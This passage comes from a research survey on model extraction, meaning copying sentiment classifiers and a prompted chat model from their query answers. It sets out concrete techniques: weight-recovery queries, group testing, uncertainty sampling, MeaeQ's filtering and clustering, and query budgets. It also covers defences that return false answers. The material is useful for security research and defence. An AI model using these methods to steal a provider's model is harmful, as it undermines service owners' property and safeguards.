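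The number of queries in this approach grows as d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the error allowed. Making the error a hundred times smaller adds only a fixed number of queries per weight. Doubling the number of features doubles the total, so for text the number of features is a bigger obstacle than precision.

### When repetition can replace fractions

Both of these methods need inputs that the attacker can adjust finely. Word counts are whole numbers, but a text can still contain two words in a ratio of 1.75 to 1 if it uses one 175 times and the other 100 times.

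Suppose the attacker writes "good" 100 times and then adds copies of "dull" until the label changes. In the example classifier, 66 copies leave a total of 2, which is positive, and 67 bring it to −1. The weight of "dull" must therefore be about 100/67 to 100/66 (1.49 to 1.52) times that of "good". This ignores the threshold, which hardly matters when the totals on each side are around 200. Once the attacker knows that 128 copies are enough to change the label, they can find the smallest number that does so in seven queries by repeatedly halving the range. With only ten copies of "good", the label would change at the seventh "dull", and the ratio could be anywhere from 1.43 to 1.67.

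This works only if the target counts repetitions. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), POPFile counts every occurrence of a word in a message, while SpamBayes and DSPAM count a repeated word only once. An attacker who can see the target's scores can check this by comparing the scores for "great" and "great great".

Some classifiers divide the counts by the length of the text. Repeating "good" in a text that contains nothing else then doesn't change the score, but changing the balance between "good" and "dull" in a mixed text still does, so the attacker can use the same method. The bigger practical difficulty is that a text made of 100 copies of "good" and 67 of "dull" looks nothing like a review. A rented API may process it anyway, but if a shop sends unfavourable reviews to an employee, the employee would notice.

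### Words that are only present or absent

If the target records only whether a word is present, the labels may not be enough to recover the weights. The example classifier then has only four possible inputs: neither word, "good" alone, "dull" alone, or both. Their totals are 0, 2, −3 and −1, so only "good" alone is positive. Changing the weight of "dull" from −3 to −2.5 or −300 would leave all four labels the same.

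Some words can't change the label of any text, even though their weights aren't zero. Suppose four words have weights of 3, 5, 9 and 14, and a fifth has a weight of 0.5. If the threshold is 12, a text with only the words weighted 3 and 9 scores exactly 12, and adding the fifth word raises it above the threshold. If the threshold is 13, the fifth word can never change the label, because no combination of the other four adds up to 13. This example illustrates Lowd and Meek's proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a word has a sign witness, which is a pair of texts that differ only in that word and get different labels.

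Four other words give only 16 combinations to check, but 60 give more than 10¹⁸. The problem is just as hard for someone who knows all the secret weights.

The attacker doesn't need to classify every word to copy the target's labels closely. If a word has no sign witness, a copy that ignores it will agree with the target on every text. Ignoring a word that changes the label only in a few strange combinations hardly affects agreement on real reviews. The theorem rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to classify every word for every list of weights, but an attacker can still test the words they care about.

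The test that needs the fewest queries is to add the word to a text just short of the threshold. In the film-review example, the text's total after 11 swaps was −0.2 and the threshold was 0, so adding any word with a weight above 0.2 makes it positive. To test for negative words, the attacker uses the other half of the boundary pair, which had a total of 0.2. Two queries therefore show whether a word is clearly positive, clearly negative or neither. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, studies how spammers can use words like these, adding ones typical of legitimate email to get a message through.

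The attacker can tell how strong a word is by adding it to texts further from the threshold. The same series of swaps produced a text with a total of −1.5 after 13 swaps and one with −3.0 after 15. The table shows the result of adding each of four words, with invented weights, to the three texts.

| Word added | Weight | Text at −0.2 | Text at −1.5 | Text at −3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| okay | 0.1 | negative | negative | negative |
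| likeable | 0.7 | positive | negative | negative |
| brilliant | 1.9 | positive | positive | negative |
| magnificent | 3.4 | positive | positive | positive |

The attacker sees only the labels, but these are enough to put the four words in order. If one word changes the label of a text and another doesn't change the label of the same text, the first has the larger weight. If the attacker starts with the middle text, two queries place a word in one of the four groups. With seven suitable texts, three queries place it in one of eight groups, so a budget of 500 could grade about 160 words. The ranking is coarse, but the texts are far closer to ordinary reviews than 100 copies of "good" are.

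Uncertainty sampling doesn't measure individual weights. Tramèr and colleagues also tested it on linear classifiers where the service itself converted categories, such as a person's occupation, into present-or-absent features. This is closer to text classification because the attacker can't set those features to arbitrary values. Lowd and Meek's searches don't work on such features, but uncertainty sampling was about as accurate as before.

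### When only a few words matter

Some training methods push most of a linear classifier's weights to exactly zero, so that only k of its d words affect its output. Testing words one at a time then wastes queries. The attacker can instead use group testing, which tests many words at once, much as a laboratory pools blood samples to find a few infected patients.

Suppose the attacker has 1,000 candidate words, of which 10 have positive weights large enough to tip a text over the threshold and the rest have weights of zero. They divide the list into ten groups of 100 and add each group to a text just short of the threshold. If the label stays negative, a single query has eliminated 100 words. If it changes, the attacker halves the group repeatedly, which isolates one responsible word in at most seven queries. Another query checks whether the rest of the group contains any more. In total this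 takes at most

10 + 10 × (7 + 1) = 90 queries

instead of 1,000. It is also close to the fewest possible. *Support Recovery in One-bit Compressed Sensing with Near-Optimal Measurements and Sublinear Time* (2025) counts the possible answers. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 words from 1,000, and it takes about 78 yes-or-no answers to distinguish them all.

A real classifier may not satisfy these assumptions. A hundred words with weights of 0.01 add up to 1, which is enough to change the label of a text that is 0.2 short of the threshold. Halving the group twice leaves 25 words with a total of 0.25, which still change the label, but after the next halving neither part does. The attacker has used several queries without finding a word that matters. The attacker can also miss words that do matter, because the weights in a group containing "superb" and "dreadful" may cancel out and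 leave the label unchanged.

One-bit compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a list of mostly zero numbers from the signs of weighted sums, can handle lists with both positive and negative numbers. A linear classifier's hard labels provide this kind of information, because the weights are the unknown list, each text determines which weights are added up, and the label shows whether the total is above the threshold. To find out whether a group's sum is zero, the method in the 2025 paper checks the signs of the sum and its negative. A text can't contain a negative number of words, but the attacker can do something similar by adding the group to both texts in a boundary pair. If either label changes, the group's sum isn't zero. This test still misses groups whose weights cancel out, so the attacker needs to test words in several different combinations.

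Gupta, Nowak and Recht (2010), in *Sample complexity for 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse classification*, give two methods that find the k words with a number of queries proportional to k × log(d), even if some answers are wrong. One fixes all its queries in advance, and the other chooses them as it goes. Choosing queries as it goes doesn't improve the order of growth, and *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (2014) shows that no method can do better than k × log(d/k). The second method copes better with weights of very different sizes, which helps when a few strong words would otherwise hide the weaker ones.

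Adaptive queries help more with measuring the weights. According to *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016), measuring them to within an error of ε takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε if the queries are fixed in advance. Methods that adjust the threshold after each answer can use fewer. An attacker can't change the target's threshold, but can get the same effect by changing the other words in the text, as a halving search does.

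These growth rates leave out a constant multiplier, which can determine whether a method fits a small budget. *One Scan 1-Bit Compressed Sensing* (Li, 2015) gives a query count of 12.3 × k × ln(d/δ) for one method that fixes its queries in advance, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 10 relevant words out of 1,000 and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 1,200 queries, more than the 1,000 needed to add each word to a text individually. For 10 out of 20,000, it is about 1,600, far fewer than 20,000 but still well over a budget of 500.

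Li's method also uses random real numbers as inputs, which a text can't supply. Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012) show in *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* that guarantees proved for inputs drawn from a bell curve can fail for other kinds of input when very few weights are nonzero. This could happen with words. Suppose only "superb" and "pleasant" have weights, of 5 and 1, and the threshold is 2. If the target ignores repetition, the label depends entirely on whether "superb" is present, and no text will reveal that "pleasant" has a weight. Ai and colleagues also prove that recovery is possible with many other kinds of random input if the weight is spread over enough words.

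Sparsity also helps an attacker who sees scores. According to *One-Bit Compressive Sensing with Partial Support* (2015), if only k of d numbers are nonzero, about k × log(d/k) exact measurements are enough to find them and their values, given suitable inputs. For 50 relevant words in a vocabulary of 20,000, k × ln(d/k) is about 300, compared with 20,001 queries for ordinary equation solving. Whether the attack would fit into 500 queries depends on the formula's constant multiplier (a multiplier of 2 would mean 600 queries) and on how many of the other 19,950 weights are really zero.

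## How well can a neural sentiment classifier be copied from a few hundred answers?

In a neural classifier, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so there is no list of word weights to recover. BERT, the target in most of the relevant experiments, has about 110 million adjustable numbers in its smaller standard version, BERT-base. A score still gives the attacker an equation, but the equation is nonlinear and has tens of millions of unknowns. Attackers therefore usually train a copy to give the same answers instead of trying to recover the target's weights. With a few hundred hard labels, the best copies have agreed with their targets on about 80% to 87% of film reviews.

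### Training a copy

The attacker usually starts from a public pretrained encoder, adds a final layer with random weights and then adjusts the whole model on the target's answers, a process known as fine-tuning. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, describe the attack as a loop:

1. The attacker collects a query pool and picks a first batch of texts at random.
2. They send the batch to the target and record its answers.
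3. They train the copy on every text and answer collected so far.
4. They run the copy on the texts still in the pool. The copy is on their own computer, so this uses no queries.
5. They use the copy's probabilities to choose the next batch, and return to step 2.

Pal and colleagues put 10% of their queries in the first batch and 20% in a validation set, which they keep out of training and use to pick the best version of the copy. They send the rest in ten equal batches. With 200 queries, that would mean 40 texts for validation, 20 in the first batch and 14 in each later one. An attacker can also skip steps 4 and 5 and send all the queries at once.

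In step 3, the training software compares the copy's probability p that a text is positive with the target's answer q, and calculates a penalty. The usual formula is

penalty = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

With hard labels, q is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. If the target labels a review positive, the penalty is 0.51 when the copy gives that label a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 when it gives 0.9. The software makes many small changes to the copy's weights, each calculated to lower the penalty on a few dozen texts.

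The same formula works with the target's scores. Suppose the target gives a review a 0.52 probability of being positive. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the copy also gives 0.52, and it rises to 1.70 if the copy gives 0.97. If the attacker sees only the label "positive", the penalty for giving 0.97 is just 0.03, so training pushes the copy to be more confident than the target.

### From 67,349 queries to 1,536

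Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried to copy BERT-large, the bigger standard version of BERT, trained on SST-2. They sent it 67,349 texts, as many as it had training examples, which would have cost about $62 at Google's prices. The texts were either sentences from Wikipedia or strings of words picked at random, and none came from film reviews.

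| Texts sent | Answers | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Scores | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Hard labels | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Random words | Scores | 90.1% | 92.8% |

The target was 93.1% accurate. Hiding the scores lowered agreement by 0.7 points, or about six of the 872 test sentences, so it gives a provider almost no protection against an attacker with this many queries.

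The result for random words is surprising because the texts have no sentiment to detect. One of them begins "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and the target rated it 77% likely to be negative. The target returns an answer for any string of words, and enough of these answers evidently reveal a lot about how it classifies real reviews.

Random words are a much poorer choice when fewer queries are available. With a tenth as many queries, about 6,700, the copy trained on random words had an accuracy of 75.9%, against 89.6% for the copy trained on Wikipedia sentences. When Krishna and colleagues trained BERT on a tenth of the real reviews with their true labels, it reached 90.4%, so at that size the target's answers to Wikipedia sentences were nearly as useful as labelled film reviews. Making ten times the original number of queries left accuracy unchanged at 91.4%.

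In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) later reran the attack on SST-2 with far fewer Wikipedia sentences. Using the target's scores for 1,536 queries, a copy of BERT-base agreed with its target on 91.6% of the test sentences. Across six pretrained models, agreement ranged from 77.3% for ALBERT to 92.2% for RoBERTa (a small version of BERT, one of the six, got only 1,024 queries). So a query budget in the low thousands can be enough, but agreement depends heavily on the model.

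### Choosing the texts

An attacker with only a few hundred queries has more reason to be selective. The loop in *ACTIVETHIEF* allows several ways of choosing the next batch, including uncertainty sampling, which ranks the texts by the entropy of the copy's probabilities:

H = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.13 when p is 0.97. With only two classes, sending the texts with the highest entropy therefore means sending those whose probability is closest to 0.5.

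Pal and colleagues tested uncertainty sampling with hard labels and a pool of Wikipedia text. Their main text targets were convolutional networks, an older design that detects short patterns of words, trained on the MR snippets and on IMDB. On MR, 10,000 random texts gave 76.5% agreement with the target, and 10,000 texts chosen by uncertainty gave 77.2%. With 30,000 queries, agreement rose to 82.4% and 83.5%. Uncertainty sampling did better than random selection in nine of ten comparisons on the two collections, usually by one to three points. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because agreement for random text on IMDB fell from 78.8% to 74.7% when the budget grew from 15,000 to 20,000 queries.

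They also tried to vary the texts by sending the ones whose probabilities were furthest from those of the texts already sent. But in a two-class task each text's probability is a single number, so this method would treat two reviews about completely different things as duplicates if both had a probability of 0.8.

In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) seek variety in the texts themselves and choose all their queries before sending any. They first filter a large collection of Wikipedia text for relevance. A public language model estimates the probability that the statement "This is a movie review" follows from each sentence, and they keep those that score at least 0.95. They had found that film reviews made better queries than general Wikipedia text, and the filter lets an attacker who has no reviews approximate them. One sentence that passed says that a critic "called the film incompetent",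 and another says that Roger Ebert "praised the film while comparing it to the original".

The second step removes near-duplicates and, like the first, uses no queries. The same language model turns each remaining sentence into a vector, and k-means clustering sorts the vectors into as many groups as there are queries in the budget, for example 201 groups for 201 queries. The attacker then sends the classifier the sentence closest to the centre of each group. This makes the attacker less likely to use several queries on similar sentences, such as ones about Roger Ebert liking a film.

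### Results with 120 to 536 hard labels

Dai and colleagues compared their method with three others, using BERT-base for both the target and the copy. The table shows average agreement over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation. "Random, in rounds" uses the loop but picks each batch at random.

| Data and queries | Random, all at once | Random, in rounds | Uncertainty sampling | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
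| SST-2, 201 | 67.8 ± 7.7% | 73.9 ± 6.9% | 74.1 ± 8.1% | 82.5 ± 3.6% |
| SST-2, 335 | 76.6 ± 6.4% | 81.6 ± 4.2% | 78.5 ± 7.6% | 84.5 ± 2.4% |
| SST-2, 536 | 78.6 ± 8.0% | 84.0 ± 3.9% | 82.8 ± 5.2% | 86.5 ± 1.5% |
| IMDB, 120 | 53.4 ± 3.8% | 55.2 ± 4.5% | 56.3 ± 4.4% | 65.3 ± 9.1% |
| IMDB, 200 | 59.8 ± 7.8% | 59.0 ± 7.5% | 62.1 ± 8.2% | 73.4 ± 4.9% |
| IMDB, 320 | 63.2 ± 8.0% | 59.8 ± 6.0% | 72.6 ± 5.5% | 79.9 ± 2.0% |

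On IMDB, a copy that labelled every review positive would agree with the target about half the time, so the copy learned almost nothing from 120 random Wikipedia sentences. Dai and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant texts, too little variety and answers that mostly carry the same label. They give the example of hate speech detection, where random Wikipedia text could produce 30 answers with one label for every answer with the other. At that ratio, 191 queries would yield about six examples of the rarer label. In their hate speech test with 191 random queries, all ten copies had exactly 50.0% accuracy, which suggests that each copy gave every text the same label.

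The filter seems to matter more than the clustering. When Dai and colleagues removed the filter, agreement on SST-2 fell at every query budget they tried. Removing the clustering reduced agreement most at the smallest budgets. This makes sense because more queries mean more groups, and an attacker with enough queries to send every sentence that passes the filter doesn't need to choose among them.

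Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, use a similar filter on image classifiers. They compare the names of the target's classes with the names of the categories in a public image collection, and draw more images from the closest categories. With 100,000 queries, their copy was 94.4% accurate on a collection of small photographs, compared with 90.7% for the best earlier method with the same number of queries. Their attack also changes how the copy is trained, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement.

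An agreement of 86.5% on SST-2 means that the copy and the target labelled about 118 of the 872 sentences differently. This agreement is less impressive given the target's accuracy of 92.6%. Any classifier with 90% accuracy must agree with that target on at least 82.6% of the sentences, even if it was trained without any of the target's answers. MeaeQ's average agreement with 201 queries was 82.5%, just below that minimum. The method is therefore most useful to someone who has neither labelled reviews nor a decent sentiment classifier.

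The standard deviations also matter, because an attacker makes only one attempt. With 536 random texts, the best of the ten copies reached 87.5%, higher than MeaeQ's average, but the mean was 78.6%, with a standard deviation of eight points. An attacker with no labelled answers left for testing can't easily tell whether their copy is a good one. MeaeQ's results were much more consistent on SST-2, but on IMDB with 120 queries they varied more than those of any other method.

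Some of this variation probably comes from how little training the copies get. Dai and colleagues train each copy on ten passes through the answers in batches of 32, or about 70 weight updates for 201 answers. The final layer starts with random weights, which may still affect the result after so few updates.

In their IMDB tests, both models read only the first 128 tokens of each review, often less than half of it, and the target's accuracy was 89.0%. A service that reads whole reviews could be easier or harder to copy.

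### Why uncertainty sampling helps so little at first

On SST-2, uncertainty sampling did about as well as random texts sent in rounds, though it looks useful when compared with random texts sent all at once. The differences between uncertainty sampling and random texts in rounds were 0.2, −3.1 and −1.2 points, all small enough to be due to chance given the variation between runs. On IMDB, uncertainty sampling had a clear advantage only with 320 queries, where it beat random texts in rounds by almost 13 points.

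(It is odd that sending random texts in rounds beat sending them all at once on SST-2, by five or six points. The texts are equally random either way, so the gap must come from differences in training or from luck. It did not appear on IMDB.)

Uncertainty sampling looks for the target's decision boundary by choosing texts near the copy's boundary, but the two can be far apart after a first batch of 20 sentences. For example, the two-word classifier adds 2 for every "good", subtracts 3 for every "dull" and has a threshold of 0.5. If none of the attacker's first texts contained "dull", the early copy might count only "good" and put its boundary between one and two of them. It would then assign the same uncertainty to a text with one "good" as to a text with one "good" and five "dull", although the target's total for the second text is −13, far below its threshold.

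The answer to that query would still be useful because it would show that "dull" matters, but querying almost any other text containing the word would show the same thing. Uncertainty sampling beats random choice only once the copy's boundary is roughly in the right place.

Tramèr and colleagues got much better results on linear targets by querying near the copy's boundary. Their targets had few features, and in most of their tests they could construct any input, including one exactly on the boundary. With text, the attacker can only choose the sentences in the pool that are closest to it. Krishna and colleagues briefly tried to construct suitable texts with HotFlip, which swaps words to change a model's output, but reported "limited success".

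Another problem with a pool of Wikipedia sentences is that a copy may give a sentence about a warship a probability near 0.5 because it expresses no opinion. The target's label for such a sentence may depend on chance events in its training. Krishna and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. They trained five models that differed only in their random starting points and scored the word overlap between their answers from 0 to 100. The average score was 90.4 on real questions, but only 53.0 on questions generated from Wikipedia passages.

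They then trained copies on different selections of generated questions. Copies trained on questions the five models agreed on did much better than those trained on questions they disagreed on, especially when there were few questions. If the same is true of sentiment, an attacker with 200 queries should use clear cases before borderline ones. MeaeQ's filter does roughly that by keeping sentences in which a critic praises or attacks a film.

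### When the attacker knows the encoder

In one situation, the attacker can go back to solving for weights. Some developers take a public encoder, leave it unchanged (or "frozen") and train only the final layer. If the attacker knows which encoder it is, they can run it themselves and see the same vector that the final layer of the target receives. For BERT-base, this vector has 768 numbers, e₁ to e₇₆₈, and the target's log-odds for a text are

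ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

This is the same equation as for a classifier that adds up word weights, with the encoder's numbers in place of the word counts. It has 769 unknowns, so the scores of any 769 texts are enough if none of the resulting equations follows from the others. The attacker can only send texts, so they can't choose the vectors freely, but Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues show that the equations are practically certain to meet this condition if the vectors are random enough.

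In a test on SST-2, a copy made with 769 queries gave the same label as the target classifier on every test sentence. Copying a smaller version of BERT, whose vectors have 512 numbers, took 513 queries. The attacker can use ordinary film-review sentences, which makes the queries hard to distinguish from those of a genuine customer.

However, both targets were poor classifiers, with accuracies of 75% and 70%. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained BERT-base's encoder along with the final layer, the classifier's accuracy rose to 91%, but the public encoder's vectors then only approximated the target's. Solving the equations with 1,821 queries gave 83% agreement. The more they let the encoder change during training, the worse the attack worked.

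They also tried a combination, in which the attacker trains a copy in the ordinary way, then solves for the final layer using the copy's encoder instead of the public one. Both steps use the same answers. With 6,734 queries, the combination raised agreement on SST-2 for three of the six models, by at most 1.3 points, made no difference for one, and slightly lowered agreement for the other two, including BERT-base. With 1,536 queries, it lowered agreement for BERT-base from 91.6% to 85.9%. An attacker with a few hundred queries would probably do better to stop after training the copy, unless the target's encoder is frozen.

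The attack needs scores even when the encoder is frozen. With only hard labels, the attacker has to copy a linear classifier with 768 features without being able to set those features to chosen values. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed about 14 hard labels per weight when they could choose the inputs, which would be almost 11,000 queries here. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected that rounding the scores could also spoil the attack, but did not test it.

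### Commercial services and prompted language models

In all these experiments, the researchers either trained the target themselves or downloaded a public model already trained for the task, so they knew what kind of text it was trained on and could test the copy on the same kind. In a 2023 paper, *Practical and Efficient Model Extraction of Sentiment Analysis APIs*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues also attacked two commercial sentiment services. Their method, PEEP, draws its queries from public text on other subjects and searches for a suitable design for the copy, because an outsider doesn't know what model the service uses. They report that PEEP was consistently more effective and efficient than earlier methods.

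Success against a commercial service is harder to measure. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that experimenters don't know the target's design or exact task, and that the provider may change the model during the study. Experimenters can still measure how often the copy agrees with the target, but only on texts they choose, and each test text uses another query.

A developer can also build a sentiment classifier without any training by instructing a general chat model to label texts. If the model is closed, the attacker can't download its encoder, but they only have to copy how it labels sentiment. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a study in which open models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but remained much less reliable on facts. That gap may matter little for a copy that only has to separate positive from negative reviews.

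Dai and colleagues tried MeaeQ on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model from 2023, which they prompted to detect hate speech. They sent it about 1,531 sentences, in numbered lists, and trained several copies on the answers. The best copy, based on the large version of RoBERTa, agreed with the chat model on 85.4% of the test texts with MeaeQ, compared with 76.6% with uncertainty sampling and 59.8% with random texts. A copy based on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, reached 79.5% with MeaeQ.

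These figures are the best of ten attempts, so they look better than the averages in the SST-2 and IMDB tests. The task was also different, and the budget was about three times the largest one for SST-2. But a numbered list puts several texts into one request, so getting 1,531 answers takes far fewer requests. That would help an attacker who can make only a limited number of requests, though the model's label for one sentence might depend on the others in the list.

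Guo and colleagues trained no copy in their 2026 attack on GPT-4o. Neither experiment shows how well a current chat model that labels sentiment could be copied from a few hundred answers.

### Comparing the published figures

Four of the studies trained copies on randomly chosen Wikipedia text, so their results ought to be comparable:

| Study | Target and data | Answers | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
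| Krishna and colleagues | BERT-large, SST-2 | Scores | 67,349 | 94.9% |
| Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues | BERT-base, SST-2 | Scores | 1,536 | 91.6% |
| Dai and colleagues | BERT-base, SST-2 | Hard labels | 536 | 78.6% |
| Pal and colleagues | Convolutional network, MR | Hard labels | 10,000 | 76.5% |

In the last two rows, the copy made with 536 queries seems to do better than the one made with 10,000. This is probably because Dai and colleagues started from a pretrained model, while Pal and colleagues trained their copy from scratch, including its representation of words. But the targets and test texts also differ. The 13-point gap between the second and third rows is just as hard to explain, because one study had three times as many queries and also had scores. Scores made little difference with 67,349 queries, but they may matter more with 500.

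Oliynyk and colleagues found the same difficulty throughout the research on image classifiers. They sorted 47 papers by what the attacker knows: the kind of data available, the form of the target's answers, and whether the copy has the same design as the target. They consider papers fairly comparable only if they match on all three, and the largest group that does has at most 11. No measure of success appears in every paper, and many omit how often the copy agrees with the target. In 29 of the 47, the researchers don't say whether they trained the copy from scratch or started from a pretrained model.

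The text experiments are getting old, too. Apart from gpt-3.5-turbo and the two commercial services, the targets all use designs from 2019 or earlier. In later work, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues reran the Wikipedia attack on BERT and four other kinds of model, and Dai and colleagues reran both that attack and uncertainty sampling with a few hundred queries. Agreement is not the only measure that matters, because a copy can be used for more than labelling reviews. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) uses copies of BERT-based sentiment classifiers to prepare adversarial examples.

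Even the number of queries can be ambiguous. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting any labels the attacker needs for a validation set, as Pal and colleagues do. Dai and colleagues use a validation set to choose the best version of each copy, but don't say whether its labels count toward the query budget. The only validation set they list for SST-2 has 8,419 sentences. If they used it for the copies as well as the target, an attacker would need those labels on top of the 201 queries to reproduce the result.

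## How much of the result comes from what the attacker already has?

Before sending any queries, an attacker has some texts, usually a pretrained encoder, and often a sentiment classifier published by someone else. All of these raise the copy's agreement with the target, and when the attacker sends a few hundred queries, they can matter more than how well the attacker chooses them.

### The source of the texts

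With a few hundred hard labels, Dai and colleagues got their best copies using MeaeQ, which picks film-related sentences out of Wikipedia. They also drew texts at random from Wikipedia, the SST-2 training sentences and the IMDB training reviews, sent them to the target trained on IMDB, and measured how often the resulting copies agreed with it. The table compares these averages with MeaeQ's.

| Queries | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, chosen by MeaeQ | SST-2, random | IMDB, random |
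|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 53.4% | 65.3% | 70.8% | 75.5% |
| 200 | 59.8% | 73.4% | 72.3% | 80.0% |
| 320 | 63.2% | 79.9% | 76.5% | 84.7% |

With 800 random queries, agreement was 66.8% when the queries came from Wikipedia, 77.4% when they came from SST-2 and 85.6% when they came from IMDB. The copy made with 120 random sentences about films was better than the one made with 800 from Wikipedia.

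Random IMDB reviews also beat MeaeQ at all three budgets. MeaeQ closed 54% to 78% of the gap between random Wikipedia text and random IMDB text. That is a substantial gain for an attacker who has no reviews, but one who can download a few hundred doesn't need the filter.

Familiar text also made the outcome more predictable. With 800 queries, the standard deviation over ten runs was 1.3 points for IMDB and 11.1 for Wikipedia.

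The IMDB column probably slightly overstates how well an outsider would do, because its reviews come from the collection the target was trained on. An outsider would normally have film reviews from elsewhere. The SST-2 column understates how well they would do, since many SST-2 training examples are short phrases and the target was trained on whole reviews.

Experiments on image classifiers show the same pattern with many more queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used only hard labels to copy classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes. Against one target, 1,000 photographs from the original collection gave 82.5% agreement, 1,000 from a similar collection gave 71.5%, and 1,000 generated images gave 66.3%. Using 45,000 generated images raised agreement to only 77.3%.

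They then used the current copy to help choose which generated pictures to send. With 1,000 queries, this changed agreement by −1.8 to +1.9 points, depending on the target. With 10,000 queries, it raised agreement with all three targets by 3.3 to 5.2 points. Their explanation is that an early copy is a poor guide to which queries are valuable, which would also fit the weak results of uncertainty sampling on SST-2.

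The starting model made an even larger difference. With 1,000 original photographs, a small network trained from scratch agreed with the three targets on 48% to 51% of test images, while a network pretrained on a large public image collection agreed on 81% to 83%. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. But the small network can learn the task, since it was 91.8% accurate when Oliynyk and colleagues trained it as a target. A pretrained text encoder gives the attacker a similar advantage. It already represents "delightful" and "charming" as similar words, so an answer about one also gives the copy information about the other.

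### A target with useless answers for unfamiliar text

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that, in general, access to the right data explains most of the success of model extraction. It describes an attacker by their in-distribution data, their other data, and their rule for choosing queries. Published attacks tend to differ in all three, so a better result could come from any of them.

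The paper's baseline attacker has a random share of the target's own training data and sends it to the target as queries, without using any other technique. The paper tests this attacker on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With 10% of the training data, the attacker's copy was 77.85% accurate, compared with 83.64% for the target, a BERT-base model. With 50%, the copy reached 81.94%.

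Ten per cent of MNLI is about 39,000 pairs, which is a small budget only relative to the full dataset. Sentiment classifiers are easier to copy. In the same study, 5% of SST-2, or about 3,400 examples, was enough for a copy nearly as accurate as its target, though that is still several times more than 500.

Shafran and colleagues next gave the attacker extra queries from other sources. The extra queries helped a lot when the attacker had only 1% of the training data, but on an image task, an attacker with 50% of the training data gained at most 1.4%.

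A simple example shows when unfamiliar queries can help. Suppose a target's boundary is a straight line through the origin, and only the stretch between x = 20 and x = 80 matters for its task. The attacker needs to find only the slope, and points outside that stretch reveal it equally well. Now suppose the target keeps this line between 20 and 80 but follows a different line below 20 and another above 80. Points outside the stretch no longer reveal the slope within it. An attacker who doesn't know where the stretch begins and ends has five numbers to find and needs at least six points. With two more lines, one on each side, there are nine numbers to find, which takes at least ten points.

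Shafran and colleagues built real targets that behave in this way:

1. The target runs its ordinary model on the query and checks the model's confidence, which they first scale down so that fewer unfamiliar inputs pass.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, the target returns the ordinary answer.
3. If not, it finds the nearest of several stored reference points and returns invented scores typical of some other class. Similar inputs tend to get similar false answers, so the answers don't look like random noise.

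Against these targets, extra queries from other sources were much less useful, and sometimes left the attacker worse off than sending none. On MNLI, the effect was weaker for Wikipedia sentences and strings of random words, which share so much vocabulary with the real data that the ordinary model was often confident about them. This case is the most like sentiment analysis, and it helps explain how 67,349 strings of random words could produce a good copy of an SST-2 classifier.

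The stricter thresholds also ruin the target for its genuine users, as the results on MNLI show:

| Confidence threshold | Genuine queries given a false answer | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 83.6% |
| 75% | 9.1% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 32.8% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 71.1% | 49.6% |
| 99% | 100% | 32.1% |

An accuracy of 32.1% is no better than guessing among three classes. If an attack fails at that threshold, we learn little about the attacker's data, because there is no working classifier left to copy. The 75% threshold is a fairer test. Shafran and colleagues present the altered target as a measurement tool, not a defence.

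It would also need redesigning for sentiment. With only two classes, "some other class" always means the opposite one, so the false answers would be the real ones reversed. An attacker could notice this by sending a few sentences with obvious sentiment.

### Scores, hard labels and true labels

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the target's answers contain information about its boundary that makes a copy more accurate than ordinary labels would. They trained the baseline attacker's copy three times on the same examples, once with the target's scores, once with its hard labels and once with the true labels from the collection. The three copies were almost equally accurate, on images and on MNLI, and took about the same time to train. They conclude that the target often serves only as a "labeling oracle", a source of labels the attacker could have got elsewhere.

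The set-up favours this conclusion because the examples were the target's own training data, on which a trained classifier is usually right and confident. If the target gives a positive training review a 0.99 probability of being positive, the copy learns practically the same thing from the score, the hard label and the true label. These would differ more on new reviews. Dai and colleagues' IMDB target was 89% accurate, so about 11 of every 100 hard labels would be wrong.

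The comparison also used accuracy as its measure, and three equally accurate copies could still differ in how often they agree with the target.

Scores do help when the attacker has little suitable data. In one of Shafran and colleagues' image experiments, an attacker with 1% of the training data filled the rest of the query budget with random images. The copy's accuracy was 26.4% with hard labels and 47.2% with scores. When the attacker had 10% of the data, the difference shrank to 1.3 points. When the attacker had 1% of the data but used photographs of house numbers instead of random images, scores raised accuracy by 7.2 points. The benefit was smaller on MNLI.

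This may reconcile their result with earlier work. Oliynyk and colleagues' review of attacks on image classifiers reports that every paper comparing scores with hard labels found that scores made better copies, and that many of those attackers used unrelated images.

### What are the labels worth?

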